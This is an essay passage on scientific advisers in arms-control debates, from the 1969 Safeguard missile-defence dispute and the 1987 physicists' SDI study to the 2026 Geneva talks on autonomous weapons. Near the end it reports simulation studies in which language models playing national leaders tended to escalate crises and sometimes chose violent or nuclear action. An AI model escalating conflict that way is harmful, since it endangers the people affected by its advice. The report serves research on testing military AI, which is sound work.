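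The Soviet Union had about 1,000 SS-11 missiles, but these were too inaccurate to threaten silos, so the danger came from a larger type, the SS-9. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), the Nixon administration expected 420 SS-9s by the mid-1970s, each with three separately aimed warheads. That would have made 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos, so the witnesses were not assuming two for every silo.

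Wohlstetter argued that the Soviet Union could make up the shortage by "reprogramming", which meant noticing when a missile had failed and quickly sending another to the same target. A simple calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose again that 80 per cent of the warheads work, and that a working warhead destroys its silo 95 per cent of the time. If the attacker has to assign every warhead in advance, 260 silos receive two warheads and 740 receive one, and about 19 per cent of the silos survive. If the attacker can replace every failure, about 1,000 working warheads reach 1,000 silos, and only 5 per cent survive. (Wohlstetter was a little more cautious than this, and assumed that 15 per cent of the failures could not be replaced.)

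Garwin accepted that reprogramming was possible in principle. But an attacker would have to select the spare missiles, compute or look up new flight paths and switch the targets within seconds. The United States had considered and rejected such a scheme for its own Minuteman missiles. He thought a Soviet planner would find it simpler to build enough warheads to send two to each silo.

Doty observed that anyone with high-school mathematics could do these sums, and that the two men would have reached the same answer from the same assumptions. Panofsky told the Senate much the same at the time, saying that the estimates differed only in their assumptions about Soviet accuracy, silo strength and Soviet tactics. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser and one of Safeguard's leading opponents, was franker, in a remark that applies to his own side too. In Time's *The ABM* he said that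 people in the debate lacked vital data, so they picked plausible numbers, and that "we use them to make whatever point serves our purpose".

### Need and adequacy

Rathjens did not think the exact percentage was very important. He told senators that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s, and that whenever that happened, Safeguard would do very little to protect it. Its large radars were so expensive that the Army could afford only a few, and only two would defend any Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union could destroy those two first, perhaps with SS-11s that were no use against silos, leaving the interceptors without radar guidance.

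Garwin also argued that Safeguard could make a difference only against attacks within a certain range of sizes. Enough Minuteman missiles would survive a smaller attack without any defence, and a larger one would exhaust Safeguard's interceptors and defeat it. If these limits were only about 10 per cent apart, the Soviet Union would find it hard to build a force that fell between them even if it tried. Doty thought that the 500 or so SS-9s usually assumed in the debate happened to be the number that made Safeguard look best.

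Doty divided the dispute into the need for a missile defence, the adequacy of Safeguard, and its political value. Supporters spoke mostly about need and opponents mostly about adequacy, so both could be right. Hardly anyone challenged the administration's political argument that Safeguard would be a useful bargaining chip in the coming arms talks with the Soviet Union.

The critics had a strong case that Safeguard was inadequate. In 1970 the Defense Department told Congress that the Soviet threat might grow considerably larger than Safeguard could handle, and that smaller radars would be a cheaper way to extend the defence. Rathjens also seems to have been closer to the truth about the timing of the threat. By the end of 1971 nobody had confirmed a Soviet test of separately aimed warheads on the SS-9, and he raised his estimate of how many American missiles would survive an attack. Wohlstetter's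 case was stronger over the longer term. *ICBM vulnerability*, a later physics article reviewing the same theory, concludes that American silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s.

### The Operations Research Society's inquiry

In November 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research, the mathematical study of how best to use equipment and people, grew out of military work in the Second World War. Wohlstetter was a member of the Society, but the scientists he accused were not. He had complained since 1963 that physicists passed off political judgements as technical ones, and now he wanted a profession to rule on particular cases.

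The accused scientists refused to take part. The Society appointed a committee of six anyway, and in September 1971 its journal published the committee's report, with ten pages of general guidelines and a long appendix on the debate. The committee mostly approved of Wohlstetter's work, but it condemned Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, among others. According to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), it called their testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg replied with a 26-page statement.

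Some of the criticism was deserved. Rathjens admitted that he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming that every failed missile could be replaced. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long history of the debate, thought Rathjens had initially made Minuteman sound safer than it was. But Margolis pointed out that Rathjens had publicly retreated from that position two months before the Senate voted, a retreat the committee did not mention.

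The committee's choice of subject mattered more than these errors. It examined the vulnerability of Minuteman at length, as Wohlstetter had asked, and barely considered whether Safeguard would protect it. It conceded that the administration had largely avoided the basic issue of how easily an enemy could counter the defence, but did so in the last two pages of a 63-page appendix whose earlier pages covered only the opponents' mistakes.

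The committee also held the two sides to different standards of proof. Wohlstetter had said that there were well-known methods of reprogramming missiles, but he gave no evidence that the Soviet Union had them. The committee spent nine pages working out how the reprogramming might be done. Panofsky had doubted another tactic, called pin-down, in which submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles in their silos until the SS-9s arrived. The committee told him that anyone who questioned pin-down had to show that no reasonable version of it would work.

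This was a choice about inductive risk. A defence planner may sensibly think it worse to overlook a real Soviet capability than to believe in an imaginary one, and so put the burden of proof on those who doubt the capability exists. A planner who worried more about waste, or about provoking the other side, would put it on those who believe the capability exists. The committee treated its own preference about where the burden should fall as a rule of professional conduct.

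Garwin also objected to the procedure, comparing the inquiry to a court with no rules, no limits on its jurisdiction and no protection for the accused. The Federation of American Scientists, which had opposed Safeguard, reported that one of the six committee members, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate and that Rathjens had once removed him from a position at a research institute. The columnist Joseph Alsop defended the committee in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971). He wrote that its members included opponents of the ABM and that the accused had turned down an offer to nominate a member.

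Leslie Edie, a vice president of the Society, gave a better defence, arguing that experts may criticise bad work in their field whoever does it. Astronomers, he said, had criticised the theories of the solar system proposed by Immanuel Velikovsky, who did not claim to be an astronomer. The journal's editor added that Rathjens had for years listed operations analysis as one of his specialities. Edie's principle seems right, but Doty noted that most of the disputed points, such as whether a witness had misread a graph, required no special knowledge of operations research. Five members of the Society's governing council opposed publication, partly because they did not think a professional society should investigate and report on individuals' behaviour.

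The report changed hardly any experts' minds. Among the people Doty knew who understood the subject well, every opponent of the ABM criticised the report and every supporter but one approved of it. It had more effect on policymakers in other fields, several of whom read it carefully and concluded that the ABM's opponents had behaved badly. The Society's authority therefore had the most influence on readers who could not easily check its findings. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, congratulated the Society's Robert Machol and predicted that experts would be more careful in front of Congress in future.

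Doty wanted congressional committees to hire small, balanced groups of scientists who would agree to stay out of the public argument. They could question witnesses as equals and demand written answers before a vote. Such a group might have made Wohlstetter explain how reprogramming would work, and Rathjens explain how he had reached 25 per cent. But it would have been hard to assemble in 1969. Doty himself wrote that none of the experts could then be considered neutral.

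*The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a retrospective on the inquiry, nevertheless calls the debate salutary, partly because the public had never before seen the technical arguments about such a decision fully explored.

### The physicists' study of beam weapons

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences but allowed research. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a system that could destroy missiles before they reached American soil. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would use satellites, and critics called it Star Wars.

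The old opponents returned to *Scientific American* the following year. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) argued that the programme was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would greatly expand the arms race. The first claim is mostly technical, while the second is a forecast about Soviet decisions.

Other physicists went beyond argument and refused SDI funding. The SDI office began giving grants to universities in 1985, explaining that it was "trying to sell something to Congress" and could use the name of a well-known institution. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed a pledge to refuse the office's money. Gronlund reports that the pledge attracted considerable press attention. It showed how many scientists objected but gave senators no new evidence about lasers.

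In November 1984 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, set up a study group of physicists, chemists and engineers to examine whether missile defence technology could work. The Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* says it did so because scientists' views diverged. Yariv, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, recalled that the public debate had been about ethics, politics and philosophy, with no thorough analysis of whether the technology was feasible.

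The group studied directed-energy weapons, which are lasers and beams of energetic particles. It had access to classified research, but the Society had asked it for an unclassified report that other scientists and the public could read. This partly solved the old problem of secrecy. Readers could not check everything, but they could follow the physics and knew that the group had seen more than it could print.

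A beam weapon would work best against a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while the rocket is still burning and most vulnerable. It must concentrate a great deal of energy on a small spot from far away. According to Physics Today, the study found that defending the entire country this way would take beams several orders of magnitude brighter than any that existed. *APS*, an article in The Scientist that printed extracts from the 424-page report in 1987, gives the necessary improvements as factors of 100 to 1 million or more. The group thought the technology was a decade or more away.

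These findings were much more robust than the 1969 estimates. Wohlstetter and Rathjens disagreed by a factor of five, and modest changes in their assumptions could account for the whole difference. If a laser has to become a thousand times brighter, an analyst who misjudges the required improvement by a factor of two, or even ten, still reaches the same conclusion.

The study's instructions did not cover kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. George Pake, who chaired the committee that reviewed the report, sent it to the Society's council in April 1987. According to Physics Today's *Postscript*, he noted in his letter that the SDI office had shifted its emphasis to these weapons while the group was at work. Under the new plans, beams would mainly help to tell warheads from decoys, a use the group had covered in less depth.

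In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Holmes (1987) complained that the group had drawn misleading conclusions about the whole programme from a study of one kind of weapon. He also wrote that it had not supported its claims about how long development would take or how easily an enemy could destroy the satellites. In *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, Robert Park (1987) replied that the study was about scientific feasibility, and that he was not surprised that the programme's promoters were trying to discredit it.

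Holmes was right about the scope, and some of the programme's opponents made the mistake he warned against. Gronlund writes that the study concluded that SDI was unworkable, but a study of beam weapons could not establish that. Holmes's complaint about timing was also partly fair, because a forecast of how quickly engineers will solve a problem is partly guesswork, as was the General Advisory Committee's five-year estimate for the hydrogen bomb. His response to the central finding about brightness was weaker.

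Peter Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people almost inevitably read political meaning into everything about such a report. The physicists who wrote this one could not prevent that, but they kept to the evidence more closely than either side had in 1969. A senator who accepted all its findings could still have voted either to cancel the programme as hopeless or to fund another ten years of research.

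President Bill Clinton cancelled SDI in 1993. Gronlund credits the scientists' opposition, but the Soviet Union had dissolved two years earlier, and that alone might have been enough to end the programme. Clinton's Pentagon then turned to ground-based interceptors that would collide with warheads, the type of weapon the 1987 study had left out. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty to deploy them. The Soviet answer to SDI had been cheaper. Velikhov's committee had recommended countermeasures and advised against copying the American system.

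The current Trump administration has returned to interceptors in orbit, which von Hippel and colleagues compare with those of the Reagan years. The 1987 findings are of little use in judging whether the new interceptors would work, because these, like the Reagan-era ones, destroy missiles by collision.

### Garwin's career

Richard Garwin took part in nearly all of these disputes. As a young physicist he helped design the hydrogen bomb. He later served on the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Defense Science Board under presidents of both parties, and for decades he consulted for the weapons laboratories and the intelligence agencies.

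After his 1968 article with Hans Bethe, Richard Garwin stayed out of the public debate over Safeguard while he sat on two official advisory bodies. He joined the debate in 1971, when the Operations Research Society published its report, and stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

Garwin's letter also attacked the idea that advisers should keep to their subject. Alain Enthoven, formerly the Pentagon's chief systems analyst, had complained that it was hard to get strictly scientific advice from scientists and strictly military advice from soldiers. Garwin thought this a serious misunderstanding. He wrote that having a doctorate in physics was no reason for someone's decades of military and technical experience to be ignored, and that an experienced scientist who withheld his best judgement from Congress would be doing it a disservice. In his experience, physical scientists had often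 suggested options that the analysts had missed.

This is a good answer to the argument from competence, at least for someone with Garwin's background, but it does not help a senator tell which of Garwin's opinions rest on physics and which on his view of Soviet leaders. In his letter, Garwin distinguishes the two fairly clearly by labelling his view of what a Soviet planner would do as his own judgement and giving the technical difficulties separately.

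When Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, Garwin had other routes into government, and he later joined the National Academy of Sciences committee that discussed arms control with Soviet scientists. He publicly opposed Reagan's missile defence programme in 1984 and the Clinton administration's planned system in 2000. Garwin (2000) described the Clinton system as designed, in theory, to stop from four or five warheads to a few tens.

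When George W. Bush took office in 2001, Garwin was chairing the State Department's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*, which relies on his account, the new administration dismissed the entire board. The dismissal alone proves little, since new governments often replace their advisers, but the department did not appoint a new board until 2005. In the meantime, the United States left the ABM Treaty and ordered the first interceptor sites in Alaska and California.

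Garwin probably kept his access for so long because few other people knew as much about both nuclear weapons and how to detect them. An adviser who was easier to replace might have lost that access. The committees had no such protection, and a president could remove every member at once.

### Did the advisers sustain the arms race?

Most histories present scientists like Garwin as a restraint on the government. The historian Benjamin Wilson disputes this in *Strange Stability* (2025). He summarised his argument in the Harvard Gazette piece *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*.

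The advisers' central idea was strategic stability, which meant keeping missiles in strong silos and in submarines that an enemy could not find, so that neither country would have a reason to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm. Wilson found that strategists were already recommending the protection of retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, contrary to the usual account that they worked out the theory first and derived their policies from it. Afterwards they used the concept flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

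Wilson traces those reasons to the advisers' employers and clients, which included weapons contractors and other powerful military institutions. He calls the advisers "R&D elites" because, he says, they always favoured more research and development on better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and as destabilising, since the first country to rearm would gain a great advantage. He points out that this conclusion was very convenient for the organisations they represented. He does not accuse them of bad faith, and thinks some never realised whose interests they were serving.

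The 1969 debate supports part of his argument. Nixon's officials said that defending Minuteman missiles would protect the American ability to retaliate, while their critics said that missile defence would provoke a larger Soviet build-up. Both sides appealed to stability, so deterrence theory could evidently support either position. In *The Politics of ABM*, Wildavsky (1969) noticed that many supporters of the ABM, who had believed strongly in nuclear deterrence, were now challenging it, while former sceptics on the left had become its firmest defenders.

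Some opponents of Safeguard also did what Wilson would predict. Panofsky and others suggested a cheaper defence of the silos with smaller radars, and the Pentagon began to develop one. Garwin defended another alternative, a system that would launch Minuteman on verified warning of an attack and would be switched on only if the Soviet threat grew much worse. This system would have made a surprise attack less attractive, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory that was supposed to reduce the danger of false alarms.

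Wilson's "always" is too strong, however. Most of Oppenheimer's committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the physicists who signed the SDI pledge turned down research money. His argument applies best to the small group of consultants who moved between government, universities and contractors.

The historian Paul Rubinson explains the scientists' failures differently in *Containing science*, arguing that officials learned to neutralise whatever kind of objection a scientist raised. They answered technical objections with rival experts, questioned the loyalty of some scientists who gave moral reasons, and sometimes used the critics' arguments for their own purposes. Scientists also held themselves back because they thought of their profession as objective and above politics.

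During the dispute over missile defence, Stanley Resor, the Secretary of the Army, wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the scientists who had criticised Sentinel in print. He wanted other scientists, "preferably" from outside the government, to answer them in print, and promised those who did every possible assistance. Nixon then used the critics' argument against defending cities when he announced a system to defend missiles.

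Rubinson concludes that the scientists were consistently defeated and that the Cold War ended for reasons unrelated to them. The ABM Treaty is an obvious counterexample, because it limited missile defences, which insiders had opposed since the 1950s. Soviet officials at first saw nothing dangerous in missile defence. From 1964 a small group of American and Soviet scientists, several of them government advisers, met privately to discuss it. Gronlund credits these meetings, along with Garwin and Bethe's article, with helping to change Soviet minds. Doty agreed that private discussions had greatly helped, and dated the shift in Soviet opinion to about the end of 1967.

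The treaty refutes the claim of consistent defeat, but it is harder to say who deserves credit for it. Nixon's officials had said that Safeguard would be a bargaining chip, and the Soviet Union signed after the United States had begun to build it. If Safeguard did serve that purpose, Wohlstetter and the senators who voted for it also helped to bring about the treaty. The available evidence does not clearly distinguish this explanation from the scientists' explanation.

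Wilson could accept the treaty as a success for the advisers and keep most of his argument. The treaty did not restrict research, and The New York Review of Books published an essay arguing that SDI really began in 1972, because scientists on both sides kept working on lasers and particle beams. The Soviet warhead stockpile also kept growing until the mid-1980s despite the treaty. The treaty's defenders saw it as a precondition for reductions. In the 1980s the Federation of American Scientists told its Soviet colleagues that the treaty was the "fulcrum" for new limits on offensive weapons, and that without it the arms race would soon speed up. Large reductions did follow, but only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

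Wilson's hardest criticism to answer is that advisers left out some options. Doty's list of questions about Safeguard is as careful as anything written on the subject. Doty asked whether Minuteman needed protection, whether Safeguard could provide it, and how the cost compared with other ways of keeping a roughly equivalent deterrent, but not whether the United States could manage with a smaller deterrent.

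## Scientists in the autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some of these weapons hardly need AI, such as the Israeli Harpy, a simple and fairly predictable drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals. Newer weapons use machine learning to recognise their targets, and much of that technology comes from civilian laboratories.

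In 1945, nearly everyone who understood the atomic bomb worked for the government. Thousands of researchers outside government now understand how image recognition fails, but they have no fixed place in the talks on limiting weapons that depend on it.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules want to add one on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). They hold a review conference every five years.

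Informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons began in 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2016 review conference replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts open to every party. Despite the group's name, most of its speakers are diplomats, supported by government lawyers and military officers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and academics can contribute, but only states make decisions. Governments also chose the members of the Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear testing, but they mostly sent seismologists.

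In 2023 the parties told the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. They also told it to bring in legal, military and technological expertise. The group met for ten days in each of the next three years, working from a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

The drafting work required legal expertise. According to the automatic transcript of a September 2026 session, published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

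Engineers had more to offer on the definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Before the group adopted its final version, the chair explained that the definition covered whatever a system could do, regardless of what it was designed for. That matters because a drone may be able to switch between asking a human for permission and attacking by itself. If the definition had depended on purpose, a manufacturer could have avoided it by describing such a drone as remotely operated.

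The chair also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its target, according to a United Nations transcript. Soldiers might pick out a particular enemy formation for it to attack, or they might give it a category, such as tanks, and leave it to identify which objects fit. A weapon used in the second way is clearly within the definition.

### Witnesses and campaigners

Scientists first took part as invited witnesses at the opening meeting in May 2014, where two roboticists gave opposing views. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, since a robot feels no fear or anger. He favoured a moratorium over a permanent ban. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted that a machine could reliably tell civilians from combatants, or judge whether an attack would do disproportionate harm.

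Arkin and Sharkey disagreed partly about how robotics would develop, a subject on which both had expertise. But they also held robots to different standards. Arkin compared robots with how soldiers actually behave, which is sometimes terrible, and Sharkey compared them with what the law demands. Research on robots cannot settle which standard a government should use.

Sharkey was already a campaigner, having founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The committee later joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and in 2013 more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and other specialists signed its call for a ban. The signers argued that there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionate force, either then or in the foreseeable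 future.

This choice about inductive risk put the burden of proof on those who wanted the weapons. The Operations Research Society had made the opposite choice in the missile-defence dispute. The 2013 signers also held that nobody should delegate decisions about violent force to machines, a moral claim that did not depend on how well robots performed.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, but much of the press coverage focused on Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, two signatories who were not AI researchers. The letter predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. It warned that they would spread easily because they needed no costly or rare materials,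 and that an arms race would be virtually inevitable if a major power pressed ahead. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

The signers knew most about feasibility, and their prediction about it has held up well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen AI-enabled military systems already in use. One is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI-based targeting. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. However, public information often does not show how much a human did in a particular attack. The signers' prediction of an arms race depended on how governments would behave, and they had no special expertise in that. They also had an interest of their own, because they feared that AI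 weapons would turn the public against AI research.

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons was set up in 2017 to provide the technical grounding that the talks lacked. Its members were researchers from several countries and disciplines. A German research institute coordinated the panel, and the German foreign ministry funded it. Its most useful contribution was probably to break "human control" into parts that an engineer could examine. Operators need enough information to understand the situation and a real chance to intervene. Designers have to build both into the weapon, and commanders have to preserve them when they use it. The panel also went beyond technical advice and recommended that states agree on a requirement of human control.

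Scientists have taken part in the talks, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that technical experts remain underrepresented and that this has affected the results. One influential definition covered only weapons that could expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, without any human intervention, which would exclude nearly every system in use. They propose stricter oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work and that contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions about lethal force. This would include software that only advises a commander, which the Geneva definition leaves out. Whether to include such software is also a policy choice, though the researchers are right that a biased recommendation can lead to a death just as a biased drone can.

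### The chemical weapons board

Scientists have a more secure role under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. The treaty itself requires the Director-General of its organisation in The Hague to set up a Scientific Advisory Board, so that the Director-General can give member states specialised advice on science and technology relevant to the treaty.

The board has 25 members, who are nominated by states and appointed by the Director-General. They serve three-year terms as individuals and can set up temporary working groups with outside specialists. The board sends its reports to the Director-General, who passes them to the states with a response. It also prepares a longer review of scientific developments before the review conference held every five years. The states can ignore this advice, but having received it, they would find it hard to claim they were unaware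 of the issues it raised.

The board's advice on knockout drugs shows how this can work. The treaty allows police to use some toxic chemicals, but it was unclear whether they were allowed to spray drugs that act on the brain. Russian forces had done so to end a siege in a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died. The board advised that nobody could use such sprays safely, because the dose that knocks one person out may kill another and the sprayer cannot control how much each person breathes in. In December 2021 the member states decided, by 85 votes to 10, that spraying these drugs was not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

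The board answered a question about doses, and governments then decided what the law allowed. They could do so despite Russia's opposition because the chemical treaty lets them vote when they cannot agree. A similar board for autonomous weapons could not overcome a veto in the CCW. It would also have to advise on rules that do not yet exist, while the chemists had a treaty to interpret.

Still, it could supply agreed definitions and test methods, which no other official body does. The UN's new scientific panel on AI does not cover military uses. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) invited the scientific community, industry and civil society to submit views on military AI for an annex to a report. The report was to focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

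### What experts can measure

Suppose a weapon uses a camera to recognise combatants. It correctly flags 99 per cent of combatants in view and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. In a laboratory test where half the images show combatants, 99 per cent of its flags would be right.

Now suppose it flies over a town of 100,000 people where one person in 1,000 is a combatant. It correctly flags 99 of the 100 combatants. But it also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 people, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags are right, or about 9 per cent. The result depends heavily on where the weapon is:

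| Combatants in the population | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | about 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 | about 1% |

To be right nine times out of ten in the third case, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one non-combatant in 9,000.

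Engineers can also test how much these error rates change in new conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the term brittleness for a system's tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions, and give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If unfamiliar surroundings raised the share of people in the town who were wrongly flagged from 1 to 5 per cent, only about 2 per cent of the flags would be right. Testers can report the range of error rates they found in the conditions they tried.

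A human check helps if there is time for it. An operator who rejected nine out of ten wrong flags, and never rejected a right one, would leave about 100 wrong flags and 99 right ones. But at 30 seconds each, checking all 1,098 flags would take about nine hours. A drone that recognises its target ten seconds before impact leaves the operator at most ten seconds. Researchers can measure how many mistakes people catch in that time, and how often they simply agree with the machine.

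A government cannot determine from these figures how many false identifications it should accept for each correct one, or whether a person must approve every attack. It could demand a better ratio in a town than on an empty battlefield, or decide that no error rate would be low enough. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, and some moral objections to these weapons would remain even if they recognised targets perfectly.

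Some of the choices are hidden in the measurements, as Douglas found with the rat liver slides. To calculate an error rate, someone must first label each person in the test images as a lawful target or not. A fighter who has surrendered or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and two lawyers might disagree about a man carrying a rifle in a village. An expert who reports 99 per cent accuracy without saying who labelled the images presents someone's legal judgement as a technical finding.

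### Checking a limit on software

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is unprepared for military AI. In their view, nobody has properly defined many of the new problems, and diplomats cannot define them alone. They therefore want AI researchers to take a leading role in the research, working with arms control specialists.

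Fujimoto and Benz's strongest evidence is about verification. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector because they carried different warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that such methods rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method exists for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

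This contrast is slightly overstated. In 1959 American and Soviet seismologists had physical measurements of the same explosions and still could not agree on their size. Identifying a type of missile with a neutron detector was also easier than what Fujimoto and Benz want done for AI, because it did not require predicting what anyone would do with the missile.

Even the easier job is hard with software, though. Suppose a treaty allowed armed drones only if a human approved each attack. An inspector could confirm that a drone required approval, but its owner could install different software the next day, and the change would not be visible from a satellite. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some drones already switch between operating with and without such approval.

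In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud, another member of the robot arms control committee, suggested checking attacks afterwards. Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the human decision behind it. It would give the treaty organisation only a short code computed from the record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If an attack looked suspicious, investigators could ask for the record and compare it with the code. The scheme would protect military secrets fairly well, but it could not expose a record falsified from the start or an attack the state had never registered.

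Some governments may resist even modest inspection. When Turkey accepted the group's 2026 report, it stated that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Without access to either, inspectors would have to judge a weapon by its behaviour in tests that its owner could choose.

Fujimoto and Benz accept that the time for AI arms control may not have come, because governments are still working out how they want to use the technology. They discuss confidence-building measures as another option, in which states exchange information without agreeing to limits. They also describe experiments that AI researchers could contribute. In one from 2024, five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, but a later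 study of 12 newer ones had similar results. Behaviour in a game may still differ from behaviour in a war. A defence ministry could run the same sort of test on a system before buying it.

Researchers are well placed to lead that work. Fujimoto and Benz also want them to help define what makes military AI destabilising, but their expertise covers less of that question. Both sides of the missile-defence debate claimed to be protecting stability. An AI researcher can show that a system cuts the time for a decision from an hour to a minute, but whether that makes war more likely depends on how governments react when they are frightened.

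### The case against new rules

According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference. The group campaigns for a ban, but the governments' own statements largely support its claim for two of the four. Those statements were made during preparations for the 2026 conference and appear in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

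Russia told the meeting that existing humanitarian law applied fully to these weapons and it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It thought autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. India worried that rules might obstruct legitimate research and stigmatise the technology. It also said that countries face different security conditions and that any rules must keep up with rapid change.

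The United States was more positive about the talks but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

Existing law does already forbid armies to use a weapon in ways that do not let them distinguish civilians from combatants. But it does not specify what error rate is too high or how long an operator must have to intervene. If each state decides these questions for itself, other states will find it hard to show that its answers are wrong.

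Tests could support or refute Russia's claim about reducing harm, which is essentially Arkin's argument of 2014. A government that relied on this claim would have good reason to welcome agreed standards of reliability. The draft text of summer 2026 contained something close to such standards in a paragraph, highlighted by the ICRC (2026), that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In the last week, the chair told delegates that some of them did not regard these terms as agreed in humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. He tried to save the paragraph by adding explanations.

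The report that the group adopted in the early hours of 5 September no longer referred to any of the four, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

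The objection to the terms was fair for explainability, since engineers have no accepted test of whether a neural network's decision has been explained. It was much weaker for reliability, which engineers measure routinely. A standing technical board could have given the diplomats definitions, so the chair did not have to draft them with two days left. The states that opposed the paragraph might have rejected the board's definitions too.

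### The 2026 review conference

The group's report was not legally binding, but it included an agreed definition and stated that complying with international law requires control and human judgement. By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. A year earlier, 42 states had declared in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

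The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing a Swiss broadcaster, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

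Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as did Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the institute behind the 2015 letter. Tegmark complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks.

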